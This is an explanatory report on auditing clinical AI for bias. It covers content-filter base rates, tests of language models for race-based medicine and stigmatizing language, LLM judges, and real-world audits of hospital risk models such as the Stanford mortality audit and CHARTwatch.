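Offensive text is probably rare in a hospital's drafts and summaries, so most of the texts that even a good filter flags will be harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 texts are offensive. A filter that catches 98% of offensive texts and wrongly flags 6.4% of harmless ones will flag about 10 offensive texts and 640 harmless ones, so only about 1.5% of its flags will be correct.

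The table repeats the calculation for other rates from the test by Li and colleagues. That test used dangerous requests and exam questions, so the rates only illustrate what might happen with offensive text in notes.

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Offensive texts caught (of 10) | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6.4% | 9.8 | 639 | 1.5% |
| 98% | 1.3% | 9.8 | 130 | 7% |
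| 46% | 0.2% | 4.6 | 20 | 19% |

If the filter only marks texts for review, a reviewer who spends a minute on each of the 640 false alarms will need almost 11 hours. If it blocks texts, clinicians lose 640 legitimate ones. The filter with the 46% catch rate creates far less work but misses more than half of the offensive texts. Whether false alarms or missed texts are worse depends on what the hospital does with flagged text, so the hospital's risk managers should decide on the threshold rather than leave it to the vendor alone.

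The false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly. If 500 of the 10,000 texts are psychiatric notes, a filter could flag 60% of them and 3.6% of the rest and still have an overall false alarm rate of 6.4%.

Benchmarks usually contain a large share of harmful texts, so their results don't show the base-rate problem. A filter that catches 98% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 6.4% of harmless ones has an F1 of 96% on a test set that is half harmful, but only 3% on the hospital's 10,000 texts. Toxicity scores can mislead for the same reason. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores to a dataset that was half toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about a 0.4% chance where one text in 1,000 is toxic.

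If a filter catches 98% of harmful texts, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of its flags to be right. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,700 harmless texts with no false alarms. A hospital has plenty of harmless text in its own notes to run this test, if staff check the notes that the filter flags.

The catch rate is harder to measure in live use. If 10 in every 10,000 texts are offensive and the filter catches 98% of them, it misses about one offensive text in every 50,000 texts, and staff who read random samples of unflagged notes would almost never find one. The practical alternative is to write offensive texts, put them into a test copy of the system, and count how many the filter catches.

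## Stereotypes that contain no offensive word

A content filter would probably pass all three of these texts. A chatbot tells a student that Black patients have thicker skin than White patients. A model that writes teaching cases describes nearly every patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as Black. A visit note calls a patient "non-compliant" because she missed doses when she couldn't get to the pharmacy.

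The claim about skin is politely worded, and recognizing that it is false takes medical knowledge. Any one of the sarcoidosis cases could describe a real patient, so the stereotype can be detected only by counting across many cases. The word "non-compliant" is stigmatizing language, which means wording in a medical record that casts doubt on or belittles a patient. A filter that checks only the note can't determine why the patient described this way missed her doses.

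In a 2025 article in *NEJM AI*, Chen and Alsentzer argue that audits designed for risk scores are inadequate for language models, which take in complex text and produce human-like answers. They apply their own guidelines to tools that draft replies to patients' messages and chatbots that offer mental health support, both of which are already in use.

An auditor can compare a risk score with what happened to the patient, but a message about chest pain has many acceptable replies. Two drafts might both be accurate even if one tells the patient to come in today and the other says to call if the pain gets worse. Chatbots are even harder to audit because a harmful assumption might emerge only after several exchanges.

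### Questions about debunked beliefs

The simplest test is to ask a model directly about beliefs that medicine has abandoned. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four models nine questions, five times each. Some questions were about kidney function and lung capacity, which doctors used to adjust for race. Others were about false beliefs, such as racial differences in skin thickness. All four models gave some race-based answers, and their answers to the same question varied between runs.

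Five runs are too few to show that a model doesn't repeat a false belief. If it does so in 10% of its answers, the chance that five answers will all be free of it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 30 runs, the chance falls to 4%.

The four models are now out of date, but a better score from a newer model would be hard to interpret. The questions have been public since 2023, so a model may have learned the right answers without becoming less likely to apply the same beliefs to a patient. An auditor should therefore write new questions and also test for each belief in a patient case, for example by asking for a pain treatment plan.

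Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, make a similar criticism of tests for stigma toward people with psychological conditions. Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, which the researchers argue miss biases in a model's reasoning. They instead look for stigmatizing language in the intermediate steps of that reasoning.

### Asking a model to invent patients

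A second test asks a model to invent many patients with a disease and compares them with real prevalence figures. Zack and colleagues introduced this version of the test in 2024 with GPT-4. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before answering. The study used 18 conditions and ten prompts, and ran each prompt 100 times per condition with each model, for a total of 36,000 invented patients.

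For each condition, they subtracted a group's share of real US patients from its share of the invented ones. They counted a difference of more than 20 percentage points as significant.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients, in points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions with a significant difference for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
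| Conditions with a significant difference by gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Reasoning evidently did not fix the problem. It is less certain whether reasoning made it worse, because the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, which used different prompts. The new prompts specified a US patient, which should have brought the results closer to US figures.

Some of the distortion may come from the question. If a model answers every request with a typical patient, all its patients will be women for a condition in which 60% of real patients are. Consistent with this, Docking and colleagues found that both models exaggerated the share of whichever gender was already more common.

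The same explanation doesn't work as well for race. Most Americans with high blood pressure are White, yet both models gave Black patients too large a share of the cases. The error may come from confusing the group at higher risk with the group that has the most cases. If a group makes up 13% of the population and has 1.5 times the risk of everyone else, it accounts for only about 18% of cases. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included statements that diseases were more prevalent in certain groups but no figures.

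*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models (Ernie, Qwen and Baichuan), also covered patients' education, income and insurance. It generated 9,000 cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B, of which 8,289 were usable, and compared them with national surveys. Men made up 79% of Ernie's patients with high blood pressure, but 42% of those in the survey. Ethnic minorities made up 20% of Qwen's patients with the condition and none of Baichuan's, compared with 10% in the survey.

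According to the paper's summary, the models consistently over-represented people with high education and high incomes. But in its results, Ernie gave 84% of its diabetes patients a low level of education, compared with 46% nationally, while Qwen gave only 15% a low level. An average over the three models would hide these opposite errors, so a hospital should test the model it uses.

The same study asked the models to rate patients' honesty, understanding and relationships from eight case descriptions. The models rated patients' relationships as healthier if the description said the patient was Han Chinese, was insured, or had more education or a higher income. With more than 51,000 responses, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the size of each difference matters more than its p-value.

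Invented patients matter most when people use them, such as to teach students or build a synthetic test set. They are weaker evidence about the care real patients would receive. Docking and colleagues leave open whether a model that invents too many Black patients with a disease also makes worse decisions about real ones.

### Scenarios written to provoke failure

Experts can also write test cases they expect a model to fail, then score its answers. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues did this in 2024 with EquityMedQA, a collection of seven sets of medical questions designed to bring out bias. Their raters used three kinds of rubrics, or lists of specific points to check, with one kind for a single answer, one for two answers to the same question, and one for answers to two questions that differed in the patient's identity or circumstances. The team concluded that audits need several methods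 and raters of varied backgrounds.

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), tested eleven models on a much wider range of failures. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios, from which the team randomly selected 690. The scenarios covered clinical accuracy, bias, privacy and toxicity, among other areas. Some included complications, such as missing context, contradictory details or a change in the patient's demographics. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 based on a rubric with seven dimensions. The table shows five of the models.

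| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the best average scores but failed at least one scenario completely. A single 0 among 690 answers lowers the average by less than 0.002, which is too little to notice. A serious failure can also be hard to detect from the score of a single answer. If the rubric's seven dimensions count equally, an answer that is perfect except for a racial stereotype scores 0.86.

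Feier and colleagues recommend looking at the lowest score and the spread. But the lowest score is a poor way to rank models, because it depends on one answer that might change on the next run. By that measure, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo ties with GPT-5 and beats Claude Opus 4.1. A hospital would learn more from a count of the serious failures and a description of each one.

The average on the bias and equity scenarios was 0.95. The paper also reports that changing a patient's demographics raised errors by 10% to 20%, which could mean a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the error rate started at 5%, a 20% relative increase would bring it to 6%, while an increase of 20 percentage points would bring it to 25%.

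### Language models as judges

Feier and colleagues had GPT-5 first score the 7,590 answers that eleven models gave to 690 scenarios. People then reviewed 760 answers, including every high-risk scenario, every disagreement between the judge and the rubric, and a random selection of routine cases. The paper says that scores became final only after human confirmation, but about 90% of them apparently rest on GPT-5's judgment alone.

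The reviewers found that the judge gave too much credit to answers whose sympathetic tone masked a missing safety step. It also sometimes missed recommendations that changed with the patient's demographics for no clinical reason. A judge that reads one answer at a time cannot detect such a change, so an auditor should give it both versions together.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it came second. That ranking may be accurate, but a judge model might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, which is another reason for outside scoring. An auditor could use a second judge from a different developer and have people score a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them.

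Human raters are not a perfect standard either. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 answers as stereotyped, but only 2 of these are the same answers. They agree on 94 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 90.5, so Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier to compare filters, is:

kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

The two raters agreed on only 2 of the 8 answers that either of them marked. Before using a judge, the auditor should have the raters discuss their disagreements and make the rubric more specific. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the judge is wrong or the rubric is vague.

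The human review also has to include answers that the judge passed. If 1% of those contain a stereotype, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

### Stigmatizing language in AI-drafted notes

Ambient documentation tools record a patient's appointment and draft the note. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared these drafts with the versions clinicians signed. The notes came from two vendors' tools in outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine. The team searched 66,297 pairs of note sections for 251 terms that earlier research had classified as stigmatizing.

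At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions, so human review made the notes slightly worse on this measure. Clinicians introduced a term into 4,074 sections that had none and removed every term from 2,371.

The measure is crude, though. The word "control" accounted for 35% of all matches in the drafts, and many of these probably came from harmless statements about a patient's blood pressure or diabetes. "Control", "believes", "unsure" and "failure" together accounted for 69%. The list also includes "non-alcoholic", part of the name of a common liver disease. *Identification and analysis of context specific stigmatizing language in clinical notes* gives another example, "resistance", which can describe a patient's behavior, a response to antibiotics or the examination of a joint.

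The increase after editing is also less alarming than it sounds. The final notes contained 3,239 more matches than the drafts, and two words, "states" and "apparently", account for about three-quarters of the difference. "Apparently" can cast doubt on a patient's account, but "the patient states" often simply reports it. Clinicians added "poor historian", a much clearer expression of doubt, only 11 times.

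Zhou and colleagues excluded about a third of the original pairs because the final section was empty. They did not compare patient groups, so the study can't show whether the tools or the clinicians describe some patients more harshly than others. It also had no notes written without AI for comparison.

Models can also use stigmatizing terms in their reasoning. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) summarizes a preprint by Yang and colleagues, who ran 107 models on 35 clinical tasks. Such terms appeared in 84% of the 3,745 model-task combinations. A combination was counted even if the terms were rare, and average rates were only about 2%. In a fifth of the combinations, the model amplified the stigma in the original notes.

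Reasoning models used stigmatizing language at a higher rate than other models (2.35% compared with 1.70%), perhaps partly because longer text gives more opportunities for a match. Models that used more of this language tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.30). Yesil Science attributes the lower accuracy to the language itself, but weaker models could both make more errors and use more stigmatizing language. Changes to the prompt reduced the rate by up to 92% without harming performance on the tasks.

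### Detecting it in context

A language model, unlike a word list, can take context into account. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* used more than 77,000 labeled intensive care notes and a small open model, Llama-3 8B. After training on labeled examples, the model correctly classified 97.2% of the test notes and 97.9% of notes from a second health system.

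These figures may overstate how well the model would do in practice, because accuracy is a weak measure when few notes are stigmatizing. The labels were also incomplete, since the model found stigmatizing notes that the annotators had missed.

Detectors probably perform worst on the least explicit stereotypes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* acknowledges that its test sentences all contained preselected keywords, so it offers little evidence about detecting stigma conveyed through tone or framing. According to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026), model size, temperature, prompt and type of note can all substantially change detection results. A hospital should test a detector on its own notes, including passages without any listed word, and then keep the settings fixed.

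### How one sentence affects a decision

*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* notes that stigmatizing terms get copied forward and read by other staff, so they can influence care long after a clinician writes them. They may also affect some groups more than others, since *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that Black patients had higher odds of having stigmatizing language in their birth admission notes. A model that uses those notes could disadvantage Black patients even if race isn't one of its inputs.

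*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stigmatizing language changes models' decisions. Clinical experts wrote a neutral case for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then inserted up to 21 stigmatizing phrases of three kinds. The examples in the table are from the paper.

| Kind | Stigmatizing version | Neutral version |
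|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "poor effort with range of motion testing" | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" |
| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
| Maligning | "based on a Google search, he has decided" that he has fibromyalgia | "based on his own research, he believes" that he might have it |

(The last neutral version contains "believes", the second most common match on the word list that Zhou and colleagues used.)

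Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans, which were scored higher for more comprehensive care. All nine tended to choose less intensive care when the case contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence changed the choices significantly, and adding more increased the effect. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Changing the patient's name, age, gender or race had much less effect than stigmatizing language.

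Some of Huang and colleagues' examples change the facts as well as the framing, although they say that only the framing differed between versions. "Frequently" running out of oxycodone is different from "sometimes" needing more, and a careful doctor might respond to that difference. More care is also not always better. The study used only four cases. The team made 128 versions of each by changing the patient's demographics, but this does not show how other cases would turn out.

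The team tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Having the model reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having it first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognize the language that influences them. They may be right, but the instructions required the rewrite to keep all the clinical information, so it would also keep any factual differences between the versions.

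### The emergency triage study

Jarrett and colleagues used real patients' records and outcomes in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they paired patients from emergency departments at Stanford and in Boston who had seemed about equally sick on arrival. Three open models had to predict which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. With neutral records, all three performed well above chance.

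The team then added one detail to the summary of the patient who later got worse. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These figures are the worst results, not averages. The frequent-visitor description caused some harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals.

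Stigmatizing wording caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes than its neutral counterpart. But as in the study by Huang and colleagues, the wording is hard to separate from the facts. UT Southwestern gives "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" as the neutral counterpart of "17 visits in the past 12 months". It also pairs "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with a description of someone who injected heroin that day, which is a different medical situation.

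This test is more relevant to care than one built on invented cases, because the patient who lost priority really did deteriorate. But the outcomes can't show whether a model should ignore the added detail. Suppose frequent visitors are, on average, less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally sick. A model that had learned this would lower their priority, and the test would count every resulting change as harmful because it always gives the label to the patient who got worse.

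The same design feature affects the finding on identity. Alexander reports that race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful changes. But if a model gives Black patients higher priority, as the models did in two of the paired-vignette studies, labelling the sicker patient as Black will make its choice look better. The result suggests that patients do not lose priority because of their race, but it does not show that race has no effect.

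A hospital could repeat the test on its own past patients, adding the label to the stable patient in half of the pairs. If the label corrects as many errors as it causes, the overall error rate will stay the same, but patients with the label will still bear the harmful errors. The hospital should also run unchanged pairs several times, because some of the model's choices will change even when the input does not.

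## What audits on real hospital patients have found

Simulations and generated images test a system only under conditions their designer chose, and the other conditions in routine care can greatly affect its performance. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes an algorithm for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that detected 87% of cases in its validation study but 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India. In those clinics, its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell as low as 14%. The algorithm did worse partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures.

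### How many hospitals test their own systems

A hospital will discover such a drop only if it tests the system on its own patients. Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 nonfederal US hospitals, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models built into their records systems. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. So only about 29% of all the hospitals used models and had tested them for bias on their own data.

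Testing may have spread since then. The share was 74% in the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, but that figure includes hospitals that had checked only some of their models, so the two surveys may not measure the same thing.

In the 2023 data, hospitals were more likely to do local testing if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. They tested billing and outpatient follow-up models less often than clinical ones, although administrative tools can do harm too. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco found that a scheduling tool used ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict who would miss an appointment, then double-booked those patients' slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. The health system chose to offer flexible times, telehealth and help with transport instead.

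### The Stanford audit

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail a local audit of two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to talk to about end-of-life wishes. One model was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, and Stanford built the other.

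Waiting a year to see who died would have delayed the audit, so Lu and colleagues asked clinicians the "surprise question" of whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year (two years in primary care). A "no" counted as a positive label. These answers are an unreliable substitute for actual deaths. In an analysis of 16 studies that the team cites, the sensitivity of such answers ranged from 12% to 93%. The audit therefore measures how well the models agree with clinicians, and only indirectly how well they predict death.

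The team collected the labels by messaging 79 primary care clinicians about 386 patients and offering them chocolates. Seventy clinicians replied, giving 338 usable labels. On the general medical wards, 18 of 22 doctors replied. In oncology, two doctors on the research team labeled the inpatients they were treating.

The team had calculated in advance how many labels it needed, based on the ratio of positive labels to the number of deaths a model predicts. If the true ratio is 1, its 95% interval runs from e^(−m) to e^m, where p is the share of positive labels, n is the number of patients and

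m = 1.96 × √[(1 − p)/(n × p)]

The target interval was 0.74 to 1.34. Reaching it takes 176 patients in primary care, where the team expected 20% of labels to be positive, and 19 in oncology, where it expected 70%. These sample sizes are for estimates across the whole patient population, whereas detecting a 10-point gap in sensitivity between subgroups takes about 200 positive patients in each, according to the planning formula given earlier.

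| Setting and model | Patients or stays | Flagged | Sensitivity | Flags clinicians agreed with | Positive labels per predicted death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Oncology, Epic | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Oncology, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Medical wards, Epic | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Medical wards, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

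Stanford's model looks much better, but the comparison favored it. Clinicians could see its flag in the patient's record, and one of the two oncologists sometimes consulted it before answering. It also flagged patients at a predicted risk of 25%, while the threshold for Epic's model on the wards was 45%. Timing probably mattered as well, because the Epic scores for oncology all came from one day in June 2021 and the oncologists answered between August 2021 and March 2022. Some patients must have become much sicker in between.

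The clearest subgroup result came from Epic's model in oncology. Among Hispanic or Latino patients whose recorded race was "Other", it flagged 2 of the 22 whom the doctors considered at risk, compared with 28 of 105 overall. Among the men in this group, it flagged 0 of 13.

Lu and colleagues called both results significant, using intervals made by resampling the patients. But resampling 13 misses can only produce 13 misses, so the interval for the men had no width at all. An exact interval runs from 0% to 25%, which overlaps the model's overall interval of 18% to 34%. An exact test of these men against everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the audit compared dozens of groups. The gap is a good reason to collect more cases. It is not yet an established fault in the model. (The paper itself recommends exact intervals for small groups in future.)

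The team treated results based on fewer than ten patients as inconclusive and reported every rate as a fraction so that readers could see the underlying counts. The team was less careful in the abstract, which states that both models had lower sensitivity for these Hispanic men, even though the finding for Stanford's model is based on two missed patients.

Even a large gap would have been hard to interpret. On the medical wards, doctors gave a positive label to 68% of non-Hispanic Asian patients and 18% of Hispanic patients with race "Other". The first group may have been much sicker, or the doctors may have judged the groups differently. The race data were also doubtful, since an earlier check at a Stanford clinic had found that recorded race often differed from the race patients reported.

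The audit took an average of 115 working hours per setting, spread over eight to ten months. Arranging the chocolates took 24 hours, while answering the questions took the clinicians about 7. A hospital that can calculate scores for past patients could use recorded deaths instead of questioning clinicians. Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023) took this retrospective approach with a model that prompts palliative care consultations, in *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*.

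### CHARTwatch and other early-warning systems

CHARTwatch is an early-warning system that a large Canadian hospital uses on its general medicine wards. It regularly estimates each patient's risk of dying in the hospital or moving to intensive care. A high-risk alert starts a standard response in which staff reassess the patient. In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) studied the system's use from late 2020 to mid-2022. For comparison, they calculated which patients it would have flagged in a period before it was running.

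Sensitivity was broadly similar across age groups, sexes, and neighborhood types, and for patients with and without housing. Specificity was lower in the oldest patients, so a larger share of those who stayed stable set off an alert. Even an accurate model could produce this pattern, because older patients are at higher risk on average, but the extra alerts could still cause alert fatigue.

The hospital had no reliable data on race, gender identity or language, so Colacci and colleagues used the makeup of patients' neighborhoods instead. A neighborhood average is a poor guide to any one patient, and using it could hide a gap between people who live on the same street.

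Unlike a simulation, this study could also measure what happened after an alert. Once the system was running, staff recorded vital signs more often in every subgroup and prescribed more antibiotics. Among high-risk patients experiencing homelessness, the share with a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants to be resuscitated, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. Colacci and colleagues' results fit the idea that a standard response helps staff have conversations they used to miss with these patients. The counts don't show how the conversations went, or whether staff were quicker to suggest limits on care.

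Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. No subgroup had a significant change in these deaths, but the subgroups were too small to expect one. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 11,400 patients per subgroup in each period, according to the planning formula. The system's main evaluation covered only 13,649 general medicine admissions in total, according to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*. The study therefore can't show whether the benefit reached all groups equally.

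Results for homeless patients also depend on who gets identified as homeless. *Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness* matched clients of homeless services to their medical charts and found that homelessness was potentially missing from the charts for 64% of their emergency visits and 39% of their admissions. The missed patients were younger and more often had family with them. An audit that relies on charts would mostly measure how well a system serves patients whose homelessness is easiest to recognize.

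Other early-warning systems have had less scrutiny. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* notes that most of those in use were never tested in important subgroups. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted Epic's Deterioration Index, but the vendor does not report its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd and colleagues (2023) tested it in eight Midwestern hospitals. Their measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. An audit that dropped patients with missing data would exclude the second group.

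### Three prediction tasks in a German study

*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems. One used US records to predict deaths in intensive care. The other two used German records, one to predict kidney transplant failure and one to sort emergency patients by urgency.

For the first two tasks, the study's main evidence of unequal performance is the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the system's average precision (the share of its flags that are right) as the threshold is lowered to catch more cases. In intensive care, the figure was 0.62 for White patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.77 for Hispanic patients. The Hispanic group had only 8 deaths, and its interval ran from 0.43 to 0.99. The Black group had 24 deaths among 270 patients. Of the comparisons by race or sex that the team tested, only the difference between White and Black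 patients was significant.

Precision depends on how common the condition is, as with content filters. In the test data, 11% of White patients and 9% of Black patients died. By a rough calculation, this difference alone would lower precision from 0.62 to about 0.55. The remaining gap may be real, but it is smaller than the published one. The AUC, which does not depend on how common death is, was 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients.

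In the triage task, when the system put a patient in the most urgent category, it was right 27% of the time for men and 16% for women. Nearly all of this gap seems to arise because urgent cases were rarer among women (1.0%, against 1.8% among men). The system caught almost the same share of urgent cases in both sexes (87% in men and 85% in women). If its error rates had been equal, the difference in rarity alone would have lowered the figure from 27% for men to about 17% for women.

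The kidney test set contained 43,945 predictions but only 297 patients, so its subgroup results are much less certain than they look. A manual check of the triage data found that about 30% of the recorded urgency levels were wrong. If nurses overrate children's urgency, for instance, a system that copies their ratings will appear accurate.

### Searching for groups without demographic labels

Most of the audits so far compared groups by characteristics such as age, sex and race, but the largest gaps may be between other groups. In *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model* (2025), a warning system had an AUC of 0.869 in medical patients and 0.677 in surgical patients. An auditor could find this gap because hospitals record who has surgery. Subgroup discovery is meant for differences between patients that nobody has recorded. A computer sorts patients into groups, and the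 auditor then measures how well the system performs in each one.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), adapted a method called DOMINO to medical images. It works as follows:

1. A general image model, CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers describing its visible features. A standard technique then shortens the list.
2. The system under audit gives its prediction for the same image.
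3. A clustering algorithm forms 15 groups whose members have similar features and similar predictions.
4. The algorithm assigns new test images to these groups, and the auditor compares each group with all the other images.

For each image and each possible group, the algorithm calculates:

fit = P(group) × P(features given the group) × P(prediction given the group)^γ

The algorithm adds up the fit over the 15 groups and adjusts the groups to make these totals as high as possible across all images. The exponent γ sets how much the predictions count. Raising it produces larger gaps in performance, but eventually the images in a group have little in common. The algorithm forms the groups without diagnoses, but the auditor needs them to count errors.

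Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real images, so Bissoto and colleagues first checked the method on chest X-rays with two added artifacts, a hospital tag in a corner and a set of bright vertical lines. In the strongest version, each artifact appeared on 80% of the images with disease and 20% of those without, so each one present multiplied the odds of disease by four and each one missing divided them by four. A model trained on these images would tend to see disease where both artifacts were present and miss it where both were absent.

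On test images where the artifacts had no link to disease, an auditor who knew only about the lines would have seen a modest gap. Discovery, which used no information about either artifact, found the much larger gaps among the four combinations. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, an October 2026 study by the same team, reports that discovery gave every combination its own group or groups. This was an easy test because the team had designed the artifacts to have a strong effect.

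The 2026 study then applied the method to 22,281 unaltered test X-rays and a model that detects enlarged hearts. The table compares the groups the method found with groups taken from the records.

| Grouping | Range of accuracy | Range of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 87% to 88% | 46% to 48% |
| Under and over 60 | 84% to 91% | 45% to 51% |
| White, Black and Asian patients | 83% to 87% | 43% to 60% |
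| All 17 recorded groups, including other findings and type of image | 80% to 94% | 39% to 60% |
| 15 discovered groups | 61% to 92% | 10% to 98% |

The gaps between the discovered groups are far larger, but the method partly creates them by sorting images according to the model's own predictions. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model called almost every image positive. The model's overall results imply that about 58% of its positive calls were right, so any group made up of positive calls would have accuracy near 60%. Similarly, a group made up mostly of negative calls will have low sensitivity. A fairer test would compare the discovered groups with groups formed from the predictions alone.

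The 2025 study's most extreme result has a similar explanation. In a set of skin lesion photographs, discovery found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions in which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. It must have labeled at least about 680 of the benign lesions malignant. A hospital would want to know about such a serious failure, though nearly all the errors were false alarms rather than missed cancers.

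Some discovered groups are worth investigating. In one group with unusually many men and patients with a high body mass index, sensitivity was just 10%. An auditor using records alone would not have found it, because sensitivity was 48% for all men and 47% for morbidly obese patients. Those figures also make it unlikely that sex and weight alone explain the misses.

Another group contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggests that the model was using the device as a sign of heart disease. After the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 X-rays with separate pacemaker labels. An improvement this small could be due to chance.

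Several groups matched nothing in the records, and the groups changed when the team replaced CLIP with a model trained on biomedical images. The method also won't reliably find unfairness to a demographic group, because the groups it forms seldom follow sex, age or ethnicity. The 2026 study recommends using it alongside the usual comparisons. If the audited model does badly on an unexplained group, a radiologist can look through that group's images for a common feature, and the hospital can send similar cases to a specialist in the meantime.

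### When care changes the evidence

Once a hospital acts on a system's alerts, its records no longer show what would have happened without them. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups would deteriorate without help, and the system flags 80 in each. In group A, staff respond quickly and prevent deterioration in half of the flagged patients. In group B, nobody responds. The records will show 60 deteriorations in group A, 40 of them flagged, for a sensitivity of 67%. In group B they will show 100, 80 of them flagged, for a sensitivity of 80%. An auditor would conclude that the system works worse for group A, even though only group A benefited from it.

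An alert can also bring about the event it predicts. CHARTwatch counts a transfer to intensive care as a deterioration, and a doctor may order the transfer because of the alert. Colacci and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring error rates on patients from before the system went live. This method cannot measure the system's effect on care, so they compared two periods for that. Other things may have changed between those periods, and they had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts.

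A system can also make it more likely that sick patients go undiagnosed and are recorded as healthy. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how a sepsis model might rate a patient as low-risk because nobody has ordered the tests. The low score could then reassure the doctor and delay the tests further. If the patient were never diagnosed, an audit would count the low score as a correct prediction, unless the audit had a second measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

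Real records also include too few patients from rare groups, which is why auditors turn to synthetic cohorts. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026) tested decision support and language models on 2,000 real messages from 1,679 patients on Medicaid. Of these patients, 62 were Hispanic and 30 were Asian, and the study presents its results by race as descriptive only. If one message in ten were urgent, an auditor would need about 2,000 messages from Asian patients to detect a 10-point gap in sensitivity. If Asian patients made up the same share as in this study, the auditor would have to collect and label more than 110,000 messages to get that many.

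## Using audit results in hospital risk management

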